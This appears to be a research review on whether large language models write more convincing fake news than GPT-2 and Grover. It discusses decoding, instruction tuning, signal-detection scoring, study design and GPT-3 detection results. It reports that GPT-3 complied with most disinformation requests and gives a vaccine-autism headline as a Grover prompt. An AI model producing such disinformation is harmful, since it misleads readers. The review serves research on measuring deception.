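# Do large language models write more convincing fake news than earlier neural generators? The evidence from human readers and how it is measured

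## The generators compared and the ways a reader can be deceived

Fake news is false information presented as news. For a long time people wrote nearly all of it, to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. In 2019 neural generators, which are neural networks that write text word by word, became able to turn a short prompt into a page of passable news prose. The two that drew most attention were OpenAI's GPT-2 and Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Large language models (LLMs) followed, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. They are far bigger than the earlier generators, and most of the later ones have had extra training to follow instructions.

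OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, listed misleading news articles first among the model's malicious uses, and the company at first released only a much smaller version. Researchers have since shown machine-written news to many readers and recorded how often it deceived them. Whether LLMs deceive readers better than GPT-2 and Grover depends on what the readers had to judge and how the researchers generated the text.

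### How a language model continues a text

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole text x of n tokens is a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

GPT-2 models the probability of a text as a product in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, starts from this formula, and Grover and GPT-3 work the same way. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the tokens that people wrote get high probabilities. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence that resembles what newspapers print can get a higher probability than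 a true one in odd wording.

A language model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing probabilities for the next one. The rule for picking tokens is called decoding. Searching for the most likely continuation works badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a made-up report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and searched for a continuation with high probability. The text got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, because each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely.

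Drawing tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, has the opposite fault. The vocabulary has a tail of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Each one is rare, but together they come up often, and one odd word then becomes part of the context for the next. On the same prompt this method turned the unicorns into Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge." Two common rules cut off the tail:

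- Top-k sampling draws only from the k likeliest tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, draws only from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

The choice between top-k and nucleus sampling matters because the number of plausible next words varies. For example, a few weekdays would hold most of the probability after "The minister resigned on", while hundreds of nouns could follow "The minister criticised the". A fixed k of 40 would allow nonsense into the first sentence and exclude good nouns from the second. Nucleus sampling instead keeps fewer or more tokens depending on how widely the probability is spread. Many systems also have a temperature setting. Lowering it moves probability towards the most likely tokens, which makes the text tidier and less varied.

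How a generator's prose reads depends on how the text was sampled and selected, as well as on the model. OpenAI made its published GPT-2 samples with top-k sampling, while Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used nucleus sampling with p = 0.96 for the articles they showed to readers in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, the Grover paper. People also discard poor drafts, so readers who see only the remaining ones are judging the selection as well as the generator. OpenAI needed a few tries to get each good GPT-2 sample, and even on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit, only about half the tries were reasonable.

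### From continuing a prompt to following a request

GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Later papers often list the same two smallest models at 124 million and 355 million. GPT-2 was trained on 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had upvoted.

To generate a news article with GPT-2, a user types the opening and the model continues it. In *Not Your Father’s Bots*, published in Majalla, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain explain that in fake news the human opening contains the central lie, and GPT-2 adds the details and quotations that make the event look real. They say the exact wording of the rest hardly matters as long as it seems topical and trustworthy. But GPT-2 also made errors that could spoil the effect. OpenAI lists repetition, abrupt changes of topic, and "fires happening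 under water" among its failures. The last is a commonsense error, a statement that conflicts with everyday knowledge even though the sentence may be perfectly grammatical.

Zellers and colleagues wanted more control over the generated article than prompting with an opening sentence gives. They kept GPT-2's architecture, with 1.5 billion parameters in the largest model, but trained it only on news, using 120 GB of articles published by 5,000 news sites between December 2016 and March 2019. They divided each article into fields (web domain, date, authors, headline and body) and marked where each field started and ended. During training, they randomly split the fields into two groups so that the model could learn to produce any field from the others.

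A user requests an article from Grover by supplying some of its details, such as a newspaper's domain, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". Grover generates the body, then a byline if the user wants one, and finally a new headline that fits the article better. Grover writes the body from the first sentence, whereas a GPT-2 article may well open with a sentence that a person wrote.

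*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. News makes up a much smaller share of its training data, so when GPT-3 was given only the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and added replies. To avoid this, the researchers put three earlier news articles into the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted. GPT-3 then followed the pattern of the examples without further training. Brown and colleagues also point out that GPT-3 has no access to the facts behind a title, so everything it writes under a real title can be guesswork.

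Until then, a user who wanted a news article had to write a prompt that an article would naturally continue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to change that with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training. They argue that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text from a random web page. InstructGPT answers that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

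The extra training has three steps, and 40 contractors supplied most of the human judgment for it.

1. The contractors write good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 trains on those answers.
2. They rank several of the model's outputs for the same request, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model.

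OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that training GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% of the computing and data used in its original training. OpenAI thought this procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. If that is right, some of the apparent progress between one LLM and the next is in following instructions, and the prose itself may have improved less.

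Models that follow instructions still make it much easier to request a news article. A user can ask in one sentence for a 300-word report on a given event, in the style of a regional paper and with two quotations, without having to write an opening or find sample articles. OpenAI recognized that following instructions also makes a model easier to misuse, and concluded that such models must refuse some requests.

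A model's refusals and failures affect which texts readers see. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked GPT-3 for tweets on subjects such as vaccines and 5G. It complied in 99 of 101 attempts when asked for accurate tweets, but in only 80 of 102 when asked for disinformation. The researchers sensibly drew their survey items only from tweets that matched the request, so readers saw none of GPT-3's failures.

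### Four outcomes that "fooled" can stand for

A text is deceptive to the extent that it leads readers to a false belief about its author or its content. Experiments on machine-written news have measured four outcomes, of which only mistaking the author and believing a false claim are deception in this sense.

The simplest kind of deception to test is a mistake about who wrote the article. In this task, called source detection, readers judge whether a person or a machine wrote it. Brown and colleagues offered five answers, from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. A reader who judges wrongly is mistaken about where the article came from, but perhaps about nothing else.

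Believing a false claim requires a truth judgment, a decision about whether the item is true or false. Spitale and colleagues asked readers both whether tweets were true and who had written them, so theirs is one of the few designs in which the two answers can be compared. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* calls the two tasks "information recognition" and "AI recognition". Truth judgments depend heavily on what the reader already knows. Someone who is sure that vaccines do not cause autism will probably reject the claim that they do, however well the article is written.

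Readers can find a text more or less credible, so researchers ask them for a score. Zellers and colleagues paid online workers to rate each article on whether its style was consistent, whether its content made sense, and how trustworthy it seemed overall. For trustworthiness, the workers judged whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. The researchers note that this question leans towards style. A reader can answer yes and still think the story is false.

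Propagandists care most about changing opinions, which researchers can measure without asking readers who wrote an article or whether it is true. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* compares how many people agree with a thesis statement after reading an article with how many agree in a control group that read nothing on the topic. A change of opinion doesn't prove that readers were deceived, because an article made up of true statements can also persuade them. Readers can also believe a fake story without changing their minds about any policy.

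Some projects measure several of these outcomes. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) used GPT-2 and reported separately on whether people could identify the author, how credible they found the story, and whether it changed their views on foreign policy.

### Why "machine-written" and "false" are different labels

A news item can be written by a person or a machine and can be true or false, which gives four combinations. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) sort news into these four groups in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*. The table adds the correct answers to the two questions a reader might face.

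| | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
| **Human author** | Ordinary reporting. Correct answers: "human", "true" | A hoax or propaganda story that a person wrote. Correct answers: "human", "false" |
| **Machine author** | An LLM's accurate paraphrase of a real report. Correct answers: "machine", "true" | An invented story from Grover or an LLM. Correct answers: "machine", "false" |

Only the items in the right-hand column are fake news. A reader who thinks a journalist wrote an accurate machine-written weather report is mistaken about the author but still gets the correct forecast. Another reader may recognize that a machine wrote the report and disbelieve the forecast for that reason. A source-detection test would give the second reader the higher score.

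Su and colleagues criticize much earlier research, including the Grover paper, for treating all machine-written news as fake, and so testing for machine authorship while discussing fake news. They concede that this was arguably reasonable when few honest publishers used generators, but it no longer is. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. An automatic detector flagged about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates in topics such as weather and technology. The flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims. Machine authorship is therefore some evidence that an article contains false claims, but testing for it is a weak substitute for checking the article.

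Schuster, Shah and colleagues made this point in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), when Grover was new. They simulated two users of one generator, a responsible one who keeps only its correct suggestions and a malicious one who keeps only the false ones. Because both use the same model, a label saying that a machine wrote the text may not help a reader decide whether to trust it. In another test they made fake news by adding and deleting the word "not" in *New York Times* articles, leaving nearly all of the journalist's wording unchanged. Items like these do not fit neatly into either row of the table. They are also fake in a narrower sense, with a few false statements inside a truthful article, whereas Zellers and colleagues studied articles that were fabricated throughout.

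Accurate machine-written news is harder to obtain than it looks. Zellers and colleagues compared human news, human propaganda and Grover's versions of both, generated from the same domains, dates and headlines. This sorts articles by author and type of outlet, which is not quite the same as sorting them by truth. Grover had only a real story's metadata to work from, so it invented the details in its "news" too. GPT-3 articles written under real titles have the same problem. Spitale and colleagues avoided it by having GPT-3 write accurate and false tweets separately and collecting both kinds from real Twitter users.

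### More convincing than what, to whom, on which outcome

The most direct test would compare LLM text with text from GPT-2 or Grover on the same subjects. Studies more often use human-written articles as the baseline, which makes their results hard to compare because the human articles differ. A clumsy propaganda piece is easier to match than a news agency report. The machine text also varies with the decoding rule, the prompt, and whether anyone discarded the bad drafts.

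The studies also used different kinds of readers. Brown and colleagues recruited from the general US population to learn how well an average internet user does the task. Spitale and colleagues used an online quiz, whose respondents came mostly from English-speaking countries and mostly held a bachelor's degree. Zellers and colleagues used qualified workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. A better generator and less attentive readers can change the score in the same way, and the scoring formulas can only partly separate the two effects.

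Comparing the generators requires similar readers and false news items on the same subjects, some from GPT-2 or Grover and some from an LLM, with comparable decoding and selection. The question is then whether readers more often take the LLM's items for human work, and whether they more often believe the false claims, give the items higher credibility ratings, or move further towards the articles' conclusions. The answers need not agree, and fewer errors in the text need not affect them equally. A fire under water reveals that a machine wrote the text and makes the event hard to believe, while a wrong plural may point to a machine without making the claim less believable.

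## How readers' answers become a measure of deceptiveness

Suppose a researcher shows readers a set of news items, half by journalists and half from a generator, and asks who wrote each one. A reader who spots a machine-written item scores a hit. A reader who calls a journalist's article machine-written raises a false alarm. Scoring begins with four proportions:

- hit rate (H): the share of machine-written items that readers flag as machine-written
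- false-alarm rate (F): the share of human-written items that readers flag as machine-written
- fooled rate: 1 − H, the share of machine-written items that readers take for human work
- accuracy: the share of all answers that are correct, which equals ½(H + 1 − F) when the two kinds of item are equally common

The same arithmetic works for truth judgments if false items replace machine-written ones, so the fooled rate is the share of false items that readers believe. Some researchers reverse the labels. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, true news is the signal to detect, so a "false alarm" means that someone believed a false item.

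### Why accuracy is not enough

In a hypothetical example with two groups of readers, Group A flags 60% of the machine-written items and 40% of the human-written ones, while Group B flags 40% and 20%, respectively.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Fooled rate | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.51 | 0.59 |
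| Bias (c) | 0 | 0.55 |

Both groups are right 60% of the time, but machine text fools group B 1.5 times as often as group A. If group A had read GPT-2 and group B an LLM, someone comparing only the fooled rates would conclude that the LLM was much more deceptive, while someone comparing only accuracy would see no difference. Neither would notice that group B is simply more inclined to answer "human".

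Research papers often leave out the false-alarm rate (F), but it can be calculated. When half the items are machine-written, the share of "machine" answers (M) is the average of the hit rate (H) and F, so F = 2M − H. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked online workers to judge stories, news and recipes by people, GPT-2 and GPT-3. For GPT-2 news, they report a hit rate of 47% and say that 60.5% of answers were "human", so M is 39.5% and F is about 32%. Their figures for GPT-3 news are slightly inconsistent. The same calculation implies 52.5% accuracy, but the paper reports 51%, so rates derived this way should be treated as approximate.

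### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among its later uses. Applied to news, the theory assumes that every text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is. Machine-written texts seem more machine-like on average than human-written ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reader answers "machine" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion.

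Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but the hit and false-alarm rates reveal how far apart they must be:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the area under the curve lies below its middle, and z(84%) is about 1 because about 84% of the area lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle. For group A, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51, and for group B it is −0.253 − (−0.842) = 0.59. A d′ of 0 means readers cannot tell the texts apart.

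The bias measure c locates the threshold relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Group A's two z-values cancel, so c is 0 and the group favours neither answer. For group B, c is −½(−0.253 − 0.842) = 0.55. The positive sign means group B's readers demand more evidence before they answer "machine". They are fooled more often than group A's readers even though they are, if anything, slightly better at telling the texts apart.

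The distinction has already changed how psychologists read results on fake news. *Bad News* is an online game that trains people to recognise manipulation. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that a reanalysis of the game's experiments found that, in all but two cases, players became more willing to call news false without getting better at telling false from true.

The fooled rate still matters, since someone spreading fake articles doesn't care whether readers accept them because the prose is good or because readers rarely suspect anything. But to attribute a difference in fooled rates to the generators, a researcher needs to know that the readers' bias was similar, which requires including human-written items in the test.

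Sensitivity can also be negative, when readers flag human texts more often than machine ones. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to chance or to people mixing up the answer buttons. With recent LLMs, it has also become plausible that judges treat signs of a machine as signs of a person, or the reverse, which is how Laubrock (2026) explains below-chance sensitivity in *Represented but misread*. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes fifteen-minute chats in which judges took GPT-5, instructed to play a persona, for the human 59% of the time. A tendency to answer "human" can't produce below-chance sensitivity by itself, because it shifts the answers for both kinds of text.

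In a small study, a reader may catch every machine text, which makes H 100% and z(H) infinite. A common remedy is to add half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts, and one item to each total, before dividing. Short tests also give coarse scores. The participants in *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* each judged only two false items, so a person could catch none, one or both. Stanislaw and Todorov add that d′ is free of bias only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which researchers can't check from yes-or-no answers. The gap between 0.51 and 0.59 in the example is too small to support a strong conclusion.

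### The same readers score differently on different tasks

Many experiments show two texts side by side and ask which one the machine wrote. This is easier than judging a single text, because the reader can compare. Each text still gives its own impression, and the reader picks the more machine-like. The difference between the two impressions averages d′, but its standard deviation is √2 times as large as that of one impression. The share of correct choices is therefore the part of the bell curve below d′/√2, and working backwards gives

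d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

A reader who chooses correctly in 60% of pairs has a d′ of 1.414 × 0.253, or about 0.36. With that sensitivity and no bias, the reader would judge only about 57% of single texts correctly. Conversely, 60% accuracy on single texts corresponds to about 64% on pairs. A fall from 60% to 57% between two studies may therefore reflect only a change from pairs to single texts.

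Published d′ values can have the same problem. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. They calculated d′ as if people had judged single texts, without dividing by √2. Their value of 0.77 for people looking for the GPT-5 answer equals about 0.54 on the single-text scale.

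The wording of the question also affected d′, which fell to 0.27 when other participants saw the same pairs but had to find the human answer. The theory predicts equal scores, since finding one answer also identifies the other. Participants apparently weighed the clues differently depending on which author they were looking for.

Some researchers let readers answer "don't know", which makes their results hard to compare with those from studies that force a choice. Imagine that out of 100 machine-written items, readers call 40 "machine" and 30 "human", and choose "don't know" for the other 30. The hit rate is 40% if every item counts, but 57% if the undecided answers are dropped. The fooled rate is 30% if the undecided answers count as correct suspicion, 43% if they are dropped, and 60% if they count as failures to detect. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity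 in online interaction* (2026) leaves "Not sure" answers out of d′ but reports them separately, so others can redo the calculation.

Rating scales and sliders collect more information than a choice between two answers. Clark and colleagues offered four answers, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and then mostly merged them into two. An analysis can instead use the whole scale. A four-point scale has three places to draw the line between "human" and "machine", and each gives its own pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates traces a curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures sensitivity without fixing a threshold. The AUC is also the probability that readers rated a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.60 therefore corresponds to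 60% correct choices between such pairs. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* applies this method to beliefs about conspiracies, partly because the method doesn't assume bell curves.

Accuracy changes with the share of machine-written items, even when the readers stay the same. If four-fifths of the items were machine-written, group B's accuracy would fall from 60% to 48%. If one-fifth were, it would rise to 72%. Telling readers the share also changes their best strategy. A reader with a d′ of 0.5 who knows that four-fifths of the items are machine-written does best by answering "machine" nearly every time.

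In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), about 98% of the news fragments were machine-written, a proportion readers didn't know. They rated each fragment on two sliders, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate. The design suits comparisons among the six LLMs that wrote the machine fragments, but it is poor for comparing LLMs with human writers because so few answers concern human text.

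Credibility ratings and opinion change can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers compare the average score for machine-written articles with the average for human-written ones, or with that of a control group that read nothing relevant. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores gives Cohen's d, which makes results from a five-point scale roughly comparable with those from a hundred-point one. Cohen's d is a different measure from d′. In a credibility study, it describes how differently people rated two sets of articles, and a value of zero means the average ratings were the same, whether high or low.

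### Texts are a sample too

A study in which a thousand people read the same ten articles has many readers but only a tiny sample of what the generator can write. The small number of articles matters because one may contain an absurd quotation that everyone notices, while the next is flawless.

Suppose a generator's articles fool 60% of readers on average, but the rate varies from article to article with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If 1,000 readers each judge one of ten articles, an analysis that treats their answers as independent gives a margin of error of about ±3 points. The real margin is closer to ±10, because sampling only ten articles adds a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, to the average. Recruiting ten times as many readers would barely reduce this margin, but using 100 articles with the same 1,000 readers would cut it to about ±4.

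*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the failure to account for variation among stimuli as a widespread and mostly ignored problem in psychology. The solution is a statistical model that includes variation among texts as well as among readers. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, add that a study with too few items may not measure what it is meant to measure. If a single GPT-3 article fools more readers than a single Grover article, the cause might be the topic, the headline or one silly sentence rather than the model.

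Research on machine-written text still often skips this step. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports 1,999 choices in which judges compared two documents and picked the one they thought was human. They chose the text whose writer had been warned about AI detection 54% of the time and the other text 46% of the time. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if judges had no preference, was 0.0002 in a test that treats every response as independent. If the judges saw the same documents repeatedly, or made several choices each, the true p-value would be higher. Zhao and colleagues designed their study more carefully. Each participant made one judgment, and the GPT-5 experiment spread 1,920 judgments over 120 pairs.

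For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a repeat study use new texts as well as new readers, and often more texts than the original had. If it reused the same texts, it could reproduce a result that depended on a quirk of those texts.

Detecting small differences also takes many answers. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%. At that power, a study needs just under 390 independent answers per generator to distinguish a fooled rate of 60% from one of 50%, and about 1,470 to distinguish 65% from 60%. These figures assume that the texts add no variation, an assumption that *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* rejects for studies of this kind. Clark and colleagues planned for 80% power, with 130 people judging five texts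 each in every condition. Many later studies are much smaller. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*, compared eight ways of producing fake health news using two evaluators and ten articles per method, which gives 20 judgments for each method. If the evaluators caught 25% of the fakes from one method, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 47% even if all the judgments were independent.

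### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

A study with low statistical power can fail to find that readers do better than chance at telling machine text from human text, even when they do. Researchers often conclude from such a statistically insignificant result that people cannot tell the two apart.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of whether people recognise AI-made text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance. The highest accuracy in this group, 67%, came from six people judging half-marathon training plans. Using the number of raters as the sample size, as Ramos does, the 95% interval for that result is roughly 30% to 90%, so the six readers may have been guessing or may have been quite good.

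Loth and colleagues make the same unsupported inference from a larger dataset. They compared the average source scores of human and machine fragments, found no significant difference (p = 0.38) and concluded that people can't tell them apart. If about 2% of their 2,318 judgments concerned human text, they had fewer than 50 judgments of human fragments. Their result would then be compatible with a difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, enough for readers shown one fragment of each kind to identify them correctly about 62% of the time. Their counts are also inconsistent. They report 1,054 participants, an average of 2.2 judgments each, but say that everyone judged at least five fragments.

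To show that two sets of texts are practically the same, a researcher has to reverse the burden of proof with an equivalence test. It works as follows:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Test whether the true difference is below the upper margin.
3. Test whether it is above the lower margin.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

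With the usual 5% threshold, an equivalence test amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside a chosen margin. Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, used such tests on ratings of Swiss political news, with a margin of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For credibility, the estimated difference between ChatGPT's articles and the journalists' was −0.009 points, with a standard error of 0.061. The 90% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.09, which is inside the margin.

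The choice of margin can change the result. In Gilardi and colleagues' data, a margin of 0.2 points is about a third of a standard deviation. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which concerns ratings of translations, sets a stricter margin of about a fifth of a standard deviation. With that margin, the credibility result would probably just pass, but the "expertise" result would fail because its interval reaches 0.18 points. Gilardi and colleagues also used only ten articles per condition, which is weak evidence for claims about ChatGPT's news in general.

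For source detection, a reasonable margin might be a d′ between −0.2 and 0.2, which means accuracy between 46% and 54% for unbiased readers of single texts. Even if readers were guessing, a study would need about 1,340 independent answers for an 80% chance of showing that d′ falls within this margin. Studies that compare pairs of texts can need somewhat fewer answers if they allow ties. *TextSeal* (2026) tests whether a hidden watermark changes how people rate an LLM's output, and it counts "no preference" as evidence that the versions are equivalent.

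Even when an equivalence test succeeds, the result depends on the readers as much as the texts. In Zhao and colleagues' data, a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, but people mostly missed these differences. Readers who learn what to look for could therefore do better on the same texts, which would be impossible if the texts were identical in style.

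### Choosing and matching the texts

A fair test removes clues unrelated to the quality of the writing, most obviously length. In Zhao and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, and participants relied heavily on this difference. GPT-5's answers no longer differed in length, but people still used length as a clue.

The easiest remedy is to cut every text at the same point. Clark and colleagues stopped at the end of the sentence after the hundredth word, and Gilardi and colleagues at 150 words, as if the reader had reached a paywall. But earlier generators tended to repeat themselves, drift off the subject or contradict an earlier paragraph, and these faults have less chance to appear in a short extract. A test on extracts may therefore make GPT-2 and Grover seem more convincing than they are, and understate how far LLMs have improved.

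Real and generated articles also need to cover the same topics, or readers may learn, for example, that the articles about local councils are the real ones. Laubrock, who tested language models as judges, matched his texts unusually closely. A model extracted the names, places, dates and numbers from each article in a local newspaper, and GPT-5.4 then wrote a new article with the same facts, length and number of paragraphs. Gilardi and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the title and the opening summary for their fully AI-generated articles. Close matching isolates style. When a generator receives less of the original, it has to invent more, so the comparison also tests whether the invented details are believable. For fake news, this looser matching is closer to real use, provided that each generator gets the same false claim.

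Giving every generator the same prompt can also favor one of them. Clark and colleagues gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 three sample articles followed by a headline and a first sentence. They acknowledge that people don't usually use GPT-2 this way. Using the same inputs keeps the comparison controlled, but GPT-3 may perform closer to its best than GPT-2 does.

Formatting errors can reveal that an article is machine-generated before anyone reads a sentence. In the same experiment, the models sometimes started a new headline in the middle of an article or printed a broken end-of-file tag. A propagandist would quickly delete these errors. Researchers who leave them in measure how deceptive the raw output is, while those who remove them measure something closer to what the public would see. Either approach is legitimate, but a study that cleans one generator's text and not another's can't compare the two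 fairly.

Hand-picking raises the same issue on a larger scale, because the best of twenty drafts can differ from the average draft more than two generations of models differ from each other. Filters that check only whether an item is usable also change the sample. Sun and colleagues had an LLM discard fake articles that were too close to their true sources. Depending on the method, between 8% and 65% of the source articles produced a fake that passed. A useful report gives the number of drafts, the rule for rejecting them and the share that passed.

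The human texts matter as much as the generated ones, because they determine the false-alarm rate. If readers flag 60% of a generator's articles and 20% of a respected broadcaster's, d′ is 1.09. If the human texts are instead clumsy propaganda that readers flag half the time, d′ drops to 0.25, even though the generator's text and its fooled rate of 40% haven't changed.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparison with articles from the quality press tests whether a machine can pass for a professional journalist, while comparison with real propaganda tests whether it could replace the people who now write propaganda. Sun and colleagues collected debunked stories from fact-checking websites, which provide human-written news already judged false. In truth tests, these stories have two drawbacks that newly generated ones don't. Some readers will remember the debunking. Fact-checkers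 also tend to pick stories that have already spread widely, so the sample probably contains unusually successful fakes.

### What readers know before they start

Asking "did a person or a machine write this?" tells readers that machines are involved. Outside an experiment, few people ask themselves the question. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. Some were told nothing about the author, while others were told that it was a person, an AI, or possibly either. Those who were told nothing assumed that a human had written the message, according to Dolan (2026) in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*.

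A warning can also change how well people detect machine-written text. Ramos's review includes a study of text conversations in which participants who knew their partner might be a chatbot identified it with 85% accuracy, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. Only 21 people took part, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Readers in nearly every source-detection experiment know that an article may be machine-written, if only because they are asked about its source. The fooled rate is therefore probably lower than the share of people who would take the same article for a journalist's work while scrolling through a news feed. Credibility and opinion studies can avoid this problem by revealing the machine's role only after readers have answered, as Gilardi and colleagues did.

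## Experiments asking whether a person or a machine wrote the news

Most source-detection experiments compare one generator with human writers, so their results are hard to compare with each other. A few teams have avoided much of this problem by testing several generators with the same protocol. Their readers mistook LLM text for human work more often than they did text from earlier generators. In the one direct comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on news articles, the difference was about ten percentage points.

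### Accuracy falls as the model grows

GPT-3 is the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, and the smallest has 125 million parameters. Because the models differ mainly in size, comparing them is a fairly clean test of how size affects readers' ability to tell generated articles from real ones. The researchers took 25 titles and subtitles from the news site Newser and had the models write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans per model took a quiz in which each title came with either the original article or the generated one. A program formatted and selected the outputs, so nobody could choose the best ones by hand.

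To check that people were making an effort, the researchers gave another group articles from a deliberately bad control, a small model that received no sample articles and picked its words more randomly than usual. Readers got 86% right on that version of the quiz, so most were paying attention.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | 95% interval | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 160 million | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% |
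| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% |

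Readers' accuracy falls from 76% to 52% as the models get larger, but the decline is uneven. Readers did better against the model with 760 million parameters than against the one with 350 million, and accuracy does not decline steadily between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, a nineteen-fold increase. If readers had no bias towards either answer, 76% accuracy would correspond to a d′ of about 1.4, 62% to 0.6 and 52% to 0.1.

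Brown and colleagues compared each model size only with the control, and all the differences are large. Comparisons between sizes matter more for judging whether newer generators are more convincing, and the published confidence intervals allow rough ones. The model with 1.3 billion parameters, the closest in size to the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion), differs from the full GPT-3 by ten points. That gap is about five times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance in recruiting readers. The three-point gap between the two largest models is one and a half times its standard error, too small to show that the last thirteen-fold increase in size made any difference.

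These intervals account for variation among readers but not among articles. Only 12% of verdicts were correct for GPT-3's most successful article, about a split in the United Methodist Church. Even for the least successful, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo, only 61% were correct. Given this spread, another 25 outputs from the same model could easily have moved its average by a few points. That alone may explain the odd result for the 760-million-parameter model.

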